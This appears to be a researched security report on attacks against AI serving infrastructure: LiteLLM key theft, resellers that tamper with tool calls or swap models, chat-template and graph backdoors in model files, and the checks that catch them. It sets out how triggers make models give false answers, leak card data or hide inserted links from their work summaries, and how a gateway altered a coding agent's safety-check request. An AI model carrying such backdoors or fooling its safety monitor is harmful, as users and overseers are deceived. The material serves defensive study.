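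Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on the company's decoy servers for LiteLLM and other AI programs. Some attackers looked for LiteLLM's master key in the running program because it was not in any file on the disk. They used Python to look up the variable that contains the key, so they, or whoever wrote their tools, had studied LiteLLM's code. Wiz doesn't report whether they got a key. The attempt may have failed, because the code Wiz reproduces starts a separate Python process, which would normally load a fresh copy of LiteLLM without the running server's values. The method in Microsoft's case was more reliable, since Linux lets a program with sufficient rights read another process's environment variables.

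Other attackers tried to make the gateway send them its master key. Zenity's *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* records more than 2,000 requests to decoy servers between April and June 2026. The requests instructed LiteLLM to contact a server the attackers controlled and to use its master key as the password.

### Why a disk scan misses the theft

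A disk scan looks for known malicious files, and sometimes for passwords left in files. If the gateway receives its master key from a separate password store when it starts, the key exists only in memory on that machine. Copying it from there does not create or change any file, so a later scan would find nothing new, and the operator might wrongly conclude that the key was safe.

Malware can also keep running after its file is gone, as it did on Akamai's decoy. On one of Wiz's decoys, attackers used CVE-2026-42271 to start a miner and then deleted the folder it came from. The attackers' code also returned a valid reply to LiteLLM's connection test, so the test appeared to succeed.

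Scans are more useful against the March package, because version 1.82.8 left a recognisable file. But a scanner could recognise the file only after someone had identified the malware, and by then the malware had sent the credentials.

The running processes are a better place to look. A gateway has little reason to start a command line or a download program, so Wiz and Microsoft both recommend alerting when it does. The database's logs could show unusual copying of the key tables. A provider's billing records, which the intruder can't alter from the gateway, could show requests that the company never made, but only after somebody uses a stolen key.

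### What the attackers took and what they could have done

The evidence of stolen keys is strong in Microsoft's LiteLLM case, where records show the attackers reading credentials and sending them out. Credentials also left the cluster in Sharma and Sedai's case. Researchers know what the March package's code did from studying and running it, but nobody has published a count of the credentials it stole. FutureSearch, which was infected, says the damage was minimal and no user data leaked.

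None of these accounts reports that attackers read the prompts passing through a gateway or altered the answers. The March malware searched for credentials, not conversations. The attackers Microsoft described could run any code on the gateway, so they could have done both.

In a laboratory demonstration, Obsidian Security researchers took over a LiteLLM server and used one of the program's extension features, which can see and change every request and answer. A developer typed only "hello" into the coding assistant Claude Code, which was connected to a model through this server. The researchers replaced the model's answer with a false tool call, and Claude Code carried it out on the developer's computer.

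Claude Code was in a mode that sends a second request to a model to check whether each action is safe. That request went through the same gateway, so the researchers altered it too and the action appeared acceptable. They then removed the false tool call from later requests, so the real model had no record of it. A safety check gives little protection against a machine it depends on. Dishonest resellers who run gateways can do the same without breaking in.

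The consequences of a theft also depend on which key the attackers have. A provider key lets them use the provider's models at the company's expense, but does not by itself let them read other people's prompts at the gateway. The master key is much more dangerous because it gives them full administrator rights. Obsidian Security points out that a full administrator of LiteLLM can register a tool that the server then runs as a program. The developers intend this, and it was still possible in version 1.88.0. Someone who steals only the master key can therefore take over the server if its administrative functions are reachable, then read and change all the traffic.

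### Which defences would have worked

Pinning, or specifying the exact version of each package to install, would have stopped the March attack before the code ran. The maintainers report that customers who used LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because it pins its versions. Pinning Trivy in LiteLLM's own build system could also have prevented the theft of the publishing keys, but only if the pin identified the file's contents. Datadog found that the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on one Trivy component to malicious code, so a project pinned to a version label could still have received malware. PyPI therefore recommends lock files that store a hash of every package.

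PyPI also recommends waiting a few days before installing any new version. A three-day wait would have avoided the malicious versions, which were available for less than three hours. Waiting can also delay security fixes. After the March attack, the maintainers told users to pin LiteLLM to version 1.82.6 or earlier until they had verified a later release. Version 1.82.6 was free of the malware but contained CVE-2026-42271, a flaw that attackers were using by the summer. An operator who followed the advice and then forgot about the pin would have been exposed to it. Wiz notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in June.

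Pinning might also have stopped the 86-second attack, if the container had accepted only packages with known hashes. Signatures would be less reliable. Sharma and Sedai describe attackers who altered a model file, published it under its old label and signed it with a genuine credential. A signature check would accept that file, but its hash would not match one recorded before the change.

Short-lived keys can't prevent a theft that takes three seconds, but they limit how long the stolen key is useful. LiteLLM has since adopted a PyPI system that issues a temporary key for each release. The attackers would have had to use such a key almost immediately, whereas the old keys worked until somebody cancelled them. Virtual keys with spending limits reduce the damage when a client loses one, but not if an intruder copies the provider keys behind them.

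Limiting outgoing traffic would not have prevented any of these break-ins, but it would have made it much harder for the attackers to send the keys out. On a LiteLLM server, blocking outgoing connections to everything except the database, the model providers and a few other services would have stopped the March malware from reaching its collection address. In Microsoft's case, it should have defeated all three ways of sending the stolen values. The rule must also cover lookups of website addresses, because attackers can hide data in the names they look up. It would be much harder to apply to a developer's laptop, which connects to many unfamiliar sites.

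Attackers can also send stolen data out through approved sites. If the malicious Trivy component could not reach its own server, it searched for a GitHub credential and used it to upload the data to a public page in the victim's account. A list of permitted sites that included GitHub would not have stopped this upload.

Authentication on the administrative functions would not have stopped the March package or the 86-second case, because the malicious code arrived as software and never had to log in. But authentication would have stopped many of the cruder attacks on exposed gateways. Expert Insights reports that Wiz scanned 3,074 public LiteLLM servers in February 2026 and found that 294, almost 10%, accepted the default master key from the documentation. Zenity's *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* found that most of the attack traffic on its decoys used no key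 or a default one.

A strong master key is not enough if the login has a flaw, and Microsoft thinks its intruders exploited such a flaw. Wiz found another flaw that made part of LiteLLM accept any key, even a single character. Operators can protect themselves by making the administrative functions unreachable from the internet, so that an attacker has to get into the company's network first.

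## Resellers of model access that alter answers

People who buy model access from a reseller send their requests to a gateway that a stranger already controls, whereas companies that ran LiteLLM had to worry about outsiders taking over their own gateway. Like any gateway, the reseller ends the client's encrypted connection and opens another to the provider, so it can read or rewrite everything that passes between them.

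The client's software can't detect when a reseller changes an answer, because it confirms only that it has reached the address in its settings, which belongs to the reseller. Stricter connection checks would only confirm the same thing. Verifying that an answer is unaltered would require something like a signature from the model's provider, and Liu and colleagues found no provider that protects answers this way.

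Requests may also pass through several resellers in a row. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full text of Liu and colleagues' paper, gives their example of a developer who buys access on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The seller gets its keys from a larger dealer, who sends requests through the commercial service OpenRouter, which passes them to the company hosting the model. All four can read and change the requests and answers, but the developer knows only the seller.

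### How often gateways tamper with tool calls

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid gateways on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Most of the gateways came from Chinese-language marketplaces and forums, and most of the free ones ran one of two ready-made open-source programs. The sample left out invitation-only services and services for large companies, so the results describe the cheap end of the market.

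According to the blog post, the researchers opened an account with each gateway and connected a coding agent to it. They ran the agent in an isolated test environment and executed every tool call the gateway returned. They watched for unexpected network connections, changed files and new processes, then used a separate agent to classify suspicious cases. They counted a gateway as malicious only if it had replaced a command or software package with one that an attacker controlled.

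One of 28 paid gateways and eight of 400 free ones altered answers. The share is higher among paid gateways, but a single paid case is too few for a comparison, though it does show that paid gateways can also tamper with answers.

The researchers also sent decoy Amazon cloud keys through the gateways. The keys had no legitimate user, so any later use meant that someone had taken them from the traffic. Someone used the keys sent through 17 of the free gateways. The researchers sent the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50 through another free gateway, and someone soon emptied the wallet. The thieves may not have been the gateways' operators, since any reseller further along the chain would have seen the same keys. The count of 17 also excludes cases where someone had copied a key but not yet used it.

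Two of the free gateways tampered only under certain conditions. One started after the first 50 requests. The other altered tool calls only when the agent seemed to be running commands without asking its user, and only in projects written in the programming languages Rust or Go. Liu and colleagues' tests could have missed gateways that tamper under other conditions, so their count of nine is a minimum.

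Wu and colleagues found no confirmed case of malicious content in 3,332 answers from 20 paid resellers. They sent separate, harmless requests for code and installation advice, and did not run the commands they received. The tests included no credentials to steal and no long working sessions. Their sample was also small. If one paid reseller in 28 tampers with tool calls, a random group of 20 would include no tampering reseller almost half the time. The result is therefore compatible with Liu and colleagues' findings and doesn't show that the market has become safer.

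In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues set up badly protected gateways of their own, which other people found and used to route customers' requests. The decoys handled about two billion tokens from 440 coding sessions and received 99 different credentials. The customers had no way to learn that their requests were passing through the researchers' machines. In 401 of the sessions, the agent was running tool calls without asking for approval, so anyone operating the gateways could have run commands on the customers' computers without a sophisticated attack.

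### Why an altered tool call does more harm than altered prose

An altered tool call can do damage more directly than a false sentence, which a reader must believe and act on and may notice is wrong. An agent carries out tool calls as part of its normal work. Xie and colleagues point out that a coding agent's tools run on the developer's machine with the developer's own authority, so an altered call can reach source code, saved passwords and company systems before anyone has read it. The agent also sends the results of each call back to the model through the gateway, which therefore receives the contents of any file the agent opens.

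The alteration can be very small. Liu and colleagues describe a gateway that keeps the tool's name and the format of the call but changes the address from which the agent downloads an installer. In another version, the gateway replaces the name of a well-known package with a misspelling that the attacker has registered in the same public index. The second change is harder to catch because the download comes from a site the developer trusts. The attacker's package also stays on the computer even if the developer later switches to an honest provider.

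To test whether agents would notice altered tool calls, the researchers built a malicious gateway and sent 1,000 requests per type of attack through each of four agent programs, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. None checked whether the tool call had changed. The altered calls arrived in valid form in 100% of cases with a changed command and 99.6% of cases with a swapped package. These figures measure delivery, not execution, because a permission request or a sandbox could still have stopped the command. Automatic approval removes the permission request, and *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* identifies the most autonomous mode as the one where these attacks work best.

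### Resellers that supply a different model

Tampering with tool calls is rarer in these studies than signs that the reseller isn't supplying what it sold. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell indirect access to proprietary models, including in countries where the provider doesn't offer them. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four had closed before the researchers finished writing.

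Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services on eight models each. They used fingerprinting, which compares a service's answers with those of known models to find the closest match. In 11 of the 24 combinations of service and model, the closest match was not the advertised model.

This figure overstates the evidence for fraud. In six of the 11 cases, the match was a weaker model. The other five matched a newer version or a close relative, and in two of these it was a larger model than the customer had ordered. One service, for instance, sold GPT-5-mini but returned answers that looked like GPT-5's. A dishonest seller would have no obvious reason to supply the more expensive product, so careless routing or a mistaken fingerprint seems more likely.

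Some of the matches to weaker models are doubtful. Two services that claimed to sell GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, scored 3.33% on the same problems when the researchers ran it themselves. A model of that size could hardly have come so close to GPT-5, so fingerprinting may have identified the wrong model. The case against the service that claimed to sell DeepSeek-Reasoner is much stronger. Its answers matched those of DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason at length before answering, and its score on the mathematics problems was 38.89 points below the official one.

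A seller can also provide worse answers without switching models. Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning reduced or turned off to save money, though they could not confirm this.

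Wu and colleagues found similar gaps with newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. At least one model performed differently from the official version at seven of ten cheap resellers, and at two of ten that charged the official price or more. At the worst reseller, Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% on the official service. But a difference this large between the price groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time if price had no effect, and Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy.

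The service a reseller supplies can also change over time. In Wu and colleagues' first test, a reseller that charged the official price did as well as the official Astra. When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, some of its answers wrongly stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while other answers to the same questions were right. The reseller may have been sending part of its traffic to an older model. A buyer who tests a service once therefore learns little about what it will supply later.

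### Cheating on cost and steering an answer

A reseller that substitutes a cheaper model saves money on every request and doesn't care what any particular answer contains, so mistakes appear wherever the cheaper model is weak. A reseller that steers answers wants a specific result, such as a command that installs its software, and can leave all other answers unaltered.

Comparing average accuracy can expose the first kind of cheating because the loss is spread over many answers. It would almost certainly miss a gateway that altered one tool call after 50 honest requests. Good test scores are therefore evidence of a service's quality but very weak evidence that its operator is honest. A poor score also doesn't show that anyone intended to mislead the client about a particular question.

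For the same question, the official service counted 36 input tokens, while two resellers reported 4,416 and a third reported 4,418. The resellers may have added thousands of words of hidden instructions, which could steer the model, or they may have inflated the count to charge more. Wu and colleagues confirmed from account balances that one reseller charged for the extra tokens, but they couldn't tell whether the hidden instructions existed.

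Hidden instructions can also have an ordinary explanation. The largest surplus, about 59,500 tokens, came from a service that seems to wrap each request in a coding program's instructions. These additions can still make answers worse. When Wu and colleagues removed an instruction about refusing requests in an early trial, Opus 5's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40, although they did not isolate the instruction as the cause.

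None of these studies reports a reseller that slanted ordinary prose, for example by recommending a product or leaving out a criticism, but they were not designed to find one. Liu and colleagues counted altered commands and packages, and Wu and colleagues searched for suspicious packages, links and commands in answers about code.

### Signed answers

Liu and colleagues propose that providers use a private key to sign the model's name, the tool call and a random number from the client's request. The client would check the signature with the provider's public key before running anything. A gateway could still alter the call, but it could not produce a valid signature for the altered version or for an answer from a different company's model.

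*The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) describes in detail a scheme for providers to sign their answers. It is one person's draft, not an adopted standard. The signature covers a random number from the client, which prevents a gateway from reusing an old signed answer. It also covers a hash of the request, because a gateway could otherwise send the provider a different question and return the signed answer to that. A gateway might also remove the signature, so each provider would publish a notice under its own domain stating whether it signs every answer. If it does, the client could treat a missing signature as a warning.

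The scheme has practical problems. Many gateways add instructions to requests for legitimate reasons, so Flores has the client report a mismatch in the request without rejecting the answer. The report would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was harmful. The signature also covers the exact bytes of the answer, so a gateway that converts answers from one company's format to another's, a main reason for using one, would break the signature unless it also passed on the original. When an answer arrives word by word, the signature can come only at the end, because it covers the whole text, so an agent would have to wait for it before running a tool call.

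A valid signature would not prove that the provider ran the model it named. Flores acknowledges that a provider could sign a false name, though the client would then have lasting evidence of the false claim. Wu and colleagues add that a signature on the answer does not show that the bill is correct. Signing also cannot protect the prompt, because the gateway reads it before the provider receives it.

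### Checks and logs on the client's computer

Signatures need the provider's cooperation, but a client can check tool calls on its own. The simplest measure is to enforce its own restrictions. Wu and colleagues told resellers not to return any tool calls, but four returned 30 in total, 24 of them from one service. The official services returned none. The researchers could not tell whether the resellers had added the calls or failed to pass on the restriction. In either case, the client's software has to refuse the calls, because the reseller may ignore a setting in the request.

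Liu and colleagues tested a stricter filter that blocks downloads from unlisted sites and installations of unlisted packages. In their artificial test set, it stopped all 1,000 malicious commands and wrongly blocked 1% of 1,000 harmless ones. The filter needs the package list because checking only the site would let the misspelled package through. But it failed every time against an attacker who knew about it and put the malicious file either on an approved site or on the computer beforehand.

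The researchers also tested software that scores each tool call for suspicious features. It caught 89% of the plainly altered commands but only half of the swapped packages, and it raised false alarms on 6.7% of harmless calls. At that rate, an agent that made 100 harmless calls in an afternoon would interrupt its user needlessly about seven times.

Logging does not block an attack, but if the client records each request and answer along with the gateway's address, investigators can later work out which sessions passed through that gateway and which credentials were exposed. The log will not contain the model's original answers, because the client receives only the gateway's version. It should also omit the credentials themselves, since attackers could steal them from the log.

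Xie and colleagues propose running the gateway inside hardware that lets the client verify the gateway's software before sending any text. Unlike the filter or the log, this could also keep the operator from reading prompts, but the reseller would have to cooperate, and one that sells stolen data would have little reason to. A client that must use an unknown reseller can still keep real credentials out of its requests and plant a decoy credential, as Liu and colleagues did. The decoy would reveal a thief only after the thief tried to use it.

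## Backdoors stored in model files

An attacker who hides a backdoor in a model file can change answers on machines the attacker has never accessed, because honest operators download the file and run it themselves. No malware runs on those machines, and the serving software works as its developers intended. A dishonest reseller, by contrast, can change answers only while clients send requests through its gateway.

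A downloaded model contains more than weights. GGUF, a popular format for models that people run on their own machines, packs the weights, settings and chat template into one file. The chat template is a program that an application must run each time someone adds a message, and the one for Google's Gemma is about 250 lines long, according to *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, an article from the software project NobodyWho. Other formats, such as ONNX, also store the model's graph, which lists every calculation and how numbers pass from one to the next.

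An attacker can alter the template or graph in a model file without changing the weights. Every copy of the file carries the change, which, like anything hidden in a model file, survives a wipe of the machine if the operator restores the altered file.

Attackers also hide ordinary malware in model files. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports four real samples on Hugging Face. One gave its attacker a remote command line, and Hugging Face removed it within two days. Malware like this has to run its own code on the machine, which gives scanners something to look for, but an altered template or graph uses only the kinds of operations that serving software performs for every model.

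Companies that create open models usually release them at full size. Other people then quantise them, rounding the weights to save memory, and upload the smaller versions. An operator who wants a small version of a well-known model will therefore often download it from a stranger, which gives attackers plenty of opportunity. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 collections in April 2026.

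### How a template backdoor works

Fogel and colleagues, who work at the company Pillar Security and at Fujitsu's European research centre, studied what an attacker could do by changing only the template. Most templates are programs in a language called Jinja2. They can read every message in a conversation, test conditions, and add text. Templates need these abilities because, for example, they should describe the available tools only if there are any.

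In 2024 a researcher found that a malicious template could exploit a flaw in one piece of serving software to run any program on the machine. The developers fixed it by restricting what templates can execute. The restriction doesn't stop the backdoor that Fogel and colleagues describe, because that backdoor only adds text to the prompt, as templates normally do.

The attacker adds fewer than ten lines. If $T$ is the original template and $m$ is the conversation, the altered template $T'$ produces

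$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi + T(m) & \text{if the latest user message contains } \tau \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is the trigger, $\pi$ is the attacker's hidden instruction, and the plus sign means that the instruction goes in front. It goes into the system section of the prompt, ahead of the operator's own instructions. Training teaches models to give this section more authority than anything a user types. Without the trigger, the two templates produce identical text, so the model has no reason to behave differently.

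The attacker chooses a trigger phrase that the intended victims are likely to type and other people seldom use. In one test the trigger was "please answer precisely". The attacker doesn't need to contact the victim or send anything to the node.

Suppose someone asks an affected model when the Suez Canal opened, and it correctly answers November 1869. If the person asks again and adds "please answer precisely", the template inserts an instruction to give wrong but believable answers, and the model replies that the canal opened in November 1867. The reply sounds confident, and the person has no sign that it is wrong. A filter that checks the user's message would not detect the instruction, because the template adds it afterwards.

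### What the tests found

The first version of *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* appeared in February 2026 and tested whether backdoors could make models give false answers or include a web link of the attacker's choice. A later version added attacks on agents.

The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, ranging from about one billion to 72 billion weights. They ran each model with the clean and the altered template, and with and without the trigger phrase. They asked 500 factual questions with known answers in each of the four combinations.

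On average, the models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly with the clean template and no trigger, and 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. Either change alone made a difference of only 1.7 percentage points on average. The trigger phrase alone could slightly affect an answer, but without the trigger, the altered template gives the model the same text as the clean one, so any difference in that case must be noise.

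Larger models generally followed the hidden instruction more closely. The smallest Llama model still answered 19.2% of the questions correctly, while the largest answered 0.2%. Qwen3-4B, another small model, still answered 67.6% correctly. Fogel and colleagues argue that models that follow instructions better are easier to exploit in this way. Their data fit that explanation but, as they acknowledge, don't prove it.

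For the other goal, the researchers used the trigger "include references if relevant" and a harmless, non-working web address. On average, the models included the address in 90% of answers when the instruction asked for a visible link, 81% when it asked for a link in a hidden comment, and 67% when it asked the model to encode the link. None of the models produced the address without both the trigger and the altered template.

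The backdoor also worked in four common serving programs: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Mistral-7B, for instance, answered between 2.0% and 3.6% of the questions correctly after the trigger, depending on the program. This is expected because each program runs the same template before the model starts. But a node is at risk only if it uses the template from the file. Fogel (2025) notes in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, the article in which Pillar Security first described the attack, that serving programs often supply their own template for simpler models. Models that call tools or process images more often depend on the template in the file.

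An agent can act on a hidden instruction immediately, whereas a false answer does harm only if someone believes it. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent an altered model and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop with invented card details. The trigger was wording that appears on a checkout page. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. In three other trials that did not reach the checkout, it sent nothing.

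In another demonstration, the phrase "make it production ready" caused a programming agent to insert a link to the attacker's script into a web application. The agent did not mention the link in its summary of its work. When someone opened the finished application, the script copied login data from their browser, so the harm reached people who had never used the model.

These demonstrations involved only a handful of trials. In the shopping test, according to their setup notes, the researchers started the server with the altered template as a separate file. The test shows what such a template can make an agent do, but it doesn't fully test an attack in which a victim downloads and runs a poisoned file.

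Larger tests gave mixed results. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, two models carried out the attacker's action in 60.9% and 68.9% of attempts. Qwen3-8B did so in 19.2%. It often reasoned about the user's task and ignored the hidden instruction, or ran out of space before acting. Without the trigger, no model carried out the action in more than 0.8% of attempts.

Defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an agent reads, gave little protection. They mark outside material as untrusted, but the template places its instruction among the trusted ones. In a second set of tests, one defence reduced the attack's success against Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but it also left the agent unable to complete any ordinary tasks.

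### Hugging Face's scans and Pillar's disclosure

Pillar Security reported the problem to Hugging Face on June 6, 2025, and published it on July 9. Fogel's article describes an altered version of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini that added malicious content only when someone asked for web page code. It answered requests for jokes or general advice normally, so casual testing would have missed the backdoor.

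The article also describes a weakness in how Hugging Face displays templates. A collection may hold several versions of a model, each in its own file, but the page showed only the template from the first file. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and altered ones in the rest. An operator might read the template on the page, find nothing wrong, and then download a file with an altered one.

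Hugging Face replied on June 13 that the issue was how its pages displayed templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the issue in later designs. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, replied that users were responsible for choosing models they trusted. That rule is reasonable only if users can see what they are trusting, but Fogel found that LM Studio's model search did not show templates and that the program loaded them automatically.

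For the later study, the researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and removed them afterwards. The site's scanners checked for known malware, unsafe ways of loading data and other recognised weaknesses, and none raised a warning. Fogel and colleagues say the scanners worked as designed, but none examined the instructions in a template. *BadTemplate* (2026), a separate study of the same kind of attack, also found that Hugging Face's checks failed to detect it.

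*BadTemplate* tested whether GPT-4o could detect harmful instructions in altered templates. GPT-4o missed the great majority, and it missed all of them in three of the datasets. A short instruction about how to label text can look harmless to a reader who doesn't know what the operator intended.

Nobody has shown that attackers are using template backdoors widely. In *Trust at Inference Time*, an article for the data-analysis company Splunk, Hodgkinson examined about 156,000 GGUF models that Hugging Face listed in January 2026. Hodgkinson's software fetched only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, enough to read the template without downloading the weights. After grouping duplicates, Hodgkinson inspected about 50 templates and found none that were malicious.

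The grouping makes this result less reassuring. Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, counted around 2,600 distinct templates on the site in the same month. Hodgkinson doesn't explain the grouping in enough detail to show that a single altered template would have remained distinct after it.

*Canary*, an anonymous and undated web page, claims that an audit of 185,000 models found 24 dangerous templates. Twenty tried to run code, and four changed the model's answers under certain conditions. The clearest of those four was in a collection with "test" in its name, so it may have been an experiment. These figures are only a lead until they are independently confirmed. Even if they are correct, four altered templates among more than 130,000 would make the attack very rare so far. Pillar Security sells software that detects such templates, so it has a commercial interest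 in the threat, but its published tests don't depend on how common the attack is.

### Reading another client's answer through a shared batch

An altered template can affect a client only through that client's own request, but an altered graph can let one client interfere with another because servers usually process several requests together.

A GPU can do thousands of calculations at once, and a single request rarely uses all of that capacity. Serving software therefore runs several requests through the model together as a batch, then returns each answer to the client that requested it. The GPU holds the clients' data in large arrays, with one position per request. In a normal model, the calculations for one position do not use numbers from another. This separation depends on the model's graph, so someone who changes the graph can remove it.

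Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) built such a backdoor in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*. They added a few operations that check whether the attacker's request begins with a secret phrase. If it does, other added operations move numbers between positions in the batch in one of three ways, which the researchers call get, set and steer.

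Suppose a patient asks an AI medical assistant about a test result, and an attacker's request is processed in the same batch. In a get attack, the attacker receives a copy of the patient's answer. The patient still receives the same answer, so they have no sign of the attack. In a set attack, the patient receives the answer to the attacker's request, so the attacker can write a question that produces harmful advice. In a steer attack, the backdoor adds numbers to the model's activations for the patient's request to push the answer in a chosen direction, such as toward a refusal.

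The get attack copies the answer but not the question. An attacker can get both by adding a steer attack that makes the model repeat the question at the start of its answer.

Together, the get and set attacks added 19 operations to a version of Gemma that already had more than 4,000, and about 8 kilobytes to its 5.7-gigabyte file. Küchler and colleagues did not measure how often these attacks succeed, because copying numbers always works once the trigger activates it.

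Steering is less predictable, so the researchers tested it on three models with two to eight billion weights. They trained one part of each model on 100 text samples to produce the behaviour they wanted, then stored the difference in the backdoor. With the best choice of layer, the models repeated the client's question in 88% to 100% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% normally. They produced a false threat to report the client to a security team in 99% to 100% of cases. A bad choice of layer could reduce the rate of threats to 3%, but an attacker can try every layer before distributing the file.

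The attacker must first get an altered model onto the node, then send requests to that node, and can't choose whose requests share the batch. Stealing a particular person's answers would therefore be difficult, though collecting answers from whichever clients are in the batch would be easier. The researchers' example also looks for the trigger in only one position in the batch. If a server assigned positions at random in batches of eight, the attacker's request would land in that position about one time in eight. A node that serves only one client would have no other client's answers to steal.

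### Proving that requests stay separate

Küchler and colleagues also wrote a program that checks a graph before anyone uses it. The program gives each client in a batch a number and follows every calculation to see which clients could have influenced the result. It doesn't have to keep a full list of them. It records only the lowest and highest client numbers, and combines two records as follows:

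$$(a_1, a_2) \star (b_1, b_2) = (\min(a_1, b_1),\ \max(a_2, b_2))$$

A value that depends only on client 2 has the record $(2, 2)$. Multiplying it by one of the model's weights leaves the record unchanged, because weights belong to no client. Adding a value from client 5 gives $(2, 5)$. The two numbers now differ, so the clients' data have mixed. No later calculation can hide this, because the minimum can only fall and the maximum can only rise.

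At the end, the program checks that each client's answer carries only that client's number. A get attack fails the check because the answer sent to the attacker could contain the victim's data. The check doesn't need the secret phrase that activates the backdoor, because it follows every path the data could take.

If a graph passes, no client's request can affect another client's answer through the calculations in that graph. This is a mathematical guarantee, which testing alone can't give. It applies only to the input sizes that the operator checked, because an attacker could write a backdoor that works at just one size. It also assumes that the serving software returns answers to the right clients and that the compiler correctly translates the graph into GPU instructions. It doesn't cover leaks through timing. A graph that gave every client false answers, without mixing their data, would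 still pass.

The researchers ran the check on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 safe at the sizes tested and found mixing in 269. The other 1,050 received neither result. The program can't give a verdict if, for example, it has no rule for one of the model's operations or can't determine the size of every array.

The 269 cases of mixing were accidental. They came from a rounding method that sets its scale from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one client's unusual values can slightly change how the model rounds another's. Küchler and colleagues think this would be hard to exploit. A failed check is a reason to examine a model, but it doesn't prove that someone attacked it.

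Checking even the largest models took less than 30 minutes on an ordinary server without a GPU, and an operator needs to check each version only once. But the program works only on ONNX files with fixed input sizes, and it can't check models whose calculations are determined as they run.

### What each inspection can find

| Inspection | Altered chat template | Altered graph |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the template with the original | Finds any change | Finds nothing |
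| Comparing the file's hash with a trusted one | Finds any change | Finds any change |
| Checking the graph for mixing | Finds nothing | Finds mixing between clients, if the program supports the model |
| Testing the model's answers | Finds the backdoor only if a test contains the trigger | Finds it only if a test contains the secret trigger and other requests share the batch |

Of these checks, comparing templates takes the least work. Fogel and colleagues released a program that extracts the templates from two files and shows the lines that differ. An attacker can disguise the trigger, for instance by encoding it, but the extra lines will still appear in the comparison.

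Many harmless templates also differ from the original, because organisations add their own instructions or fix mistakes. Fogel and colleagues conclude that flagging every difference would be impractical across a whole sharing site. An operator with five models, however, can read each changed line. Serving software can also load a template from a separate file, as in the researchers' shopping test, so an operator can get the template from the model's creator and ignore the one in the download.

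Fogel and colleagues also suggest that sharing sites scan for templates that search the user's message for a particular phrase and then add an instruction. Such a scan would have caught their own altered files, but an attacker who knew about it could disguise the pattern. Banning conditional statements in templates would break legitimate features such as tool calling.

Checking a file's hash would reveal even a tiny addition to the graph, but only if the operator has a trusted hash to compare against. If a volunteer made the quantised version, the model's creator has never published a hash for it. A hash from the page that offers the altered file will match that file, so it can't expose the change. An operator can avoid the problem by downloading the original weights and quantising them, which takes more time and storage.

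The hash must also cover everything the node loads. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) describes a prototype that checks the hash and signature of a model's weights and refuses to load them if either is wrong. This check would miss an altered template in a separate file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that a signature likewise protects only the exact item signed, and recommends signing the whole package, including the settings and other metadata.

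Testing answers is the weakest check against a hidden trigger. Fogel and colleagues asked 500 questions without the trigger and found no meaningful loss of accuracy, and asking 5,000 more would not have changed that. A test could include an ordinary phrase such as "please answer precisely" by chance, but hardly anyone would guess the secret phrase in the graph. Even a tester who used the correct phrase would see no theft if they sent requests one at a time, because the batch would contain no other client's data.

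Records from the node can help after an attack. If the operator saves the final text that the template produces, the hidden instruction will appear there whenever a user has activated it. The client's log would contain only the question and the false answer. The saved text also includes clients' prompts, so the operator would have to protect the records from intruders.

Attestation shows only that a node has loaded what somebody approved. If the approved model file already contains a backdoor, the node can pass the check and still give the attacker's answers. Küchler and colleagues warn that their attack could bypass a trusted execution environment in the same way, because the copying takes place inside the protected area as part of the model's normal work. Once somebody has identified the poisoned file and removed its hash from the approved list, a node that still loads the file will fail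 the check.

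## Models split across many owners' machines

An operator can check that a model file is clean, but only on their own machine. When independent owners each run part of a model, the client depends on all of them. Malware on any one machine can read the data passing through it and change what that machine sends to the next, even if every owner installed the correct file.

### How Petals divides a model

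Petals is an open-source system that lets volunteers run a large model together over the internet. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes using it to run BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights. BLOOM needs 352 gigabytes of GPU memory at 16 bits per weight, and a volunteer's gaming GPU may have only 8. If every machine had only 8 gigabytes, the model would have to be split across 44 of them. Storing each weight in 8 bits cuts this to 22.

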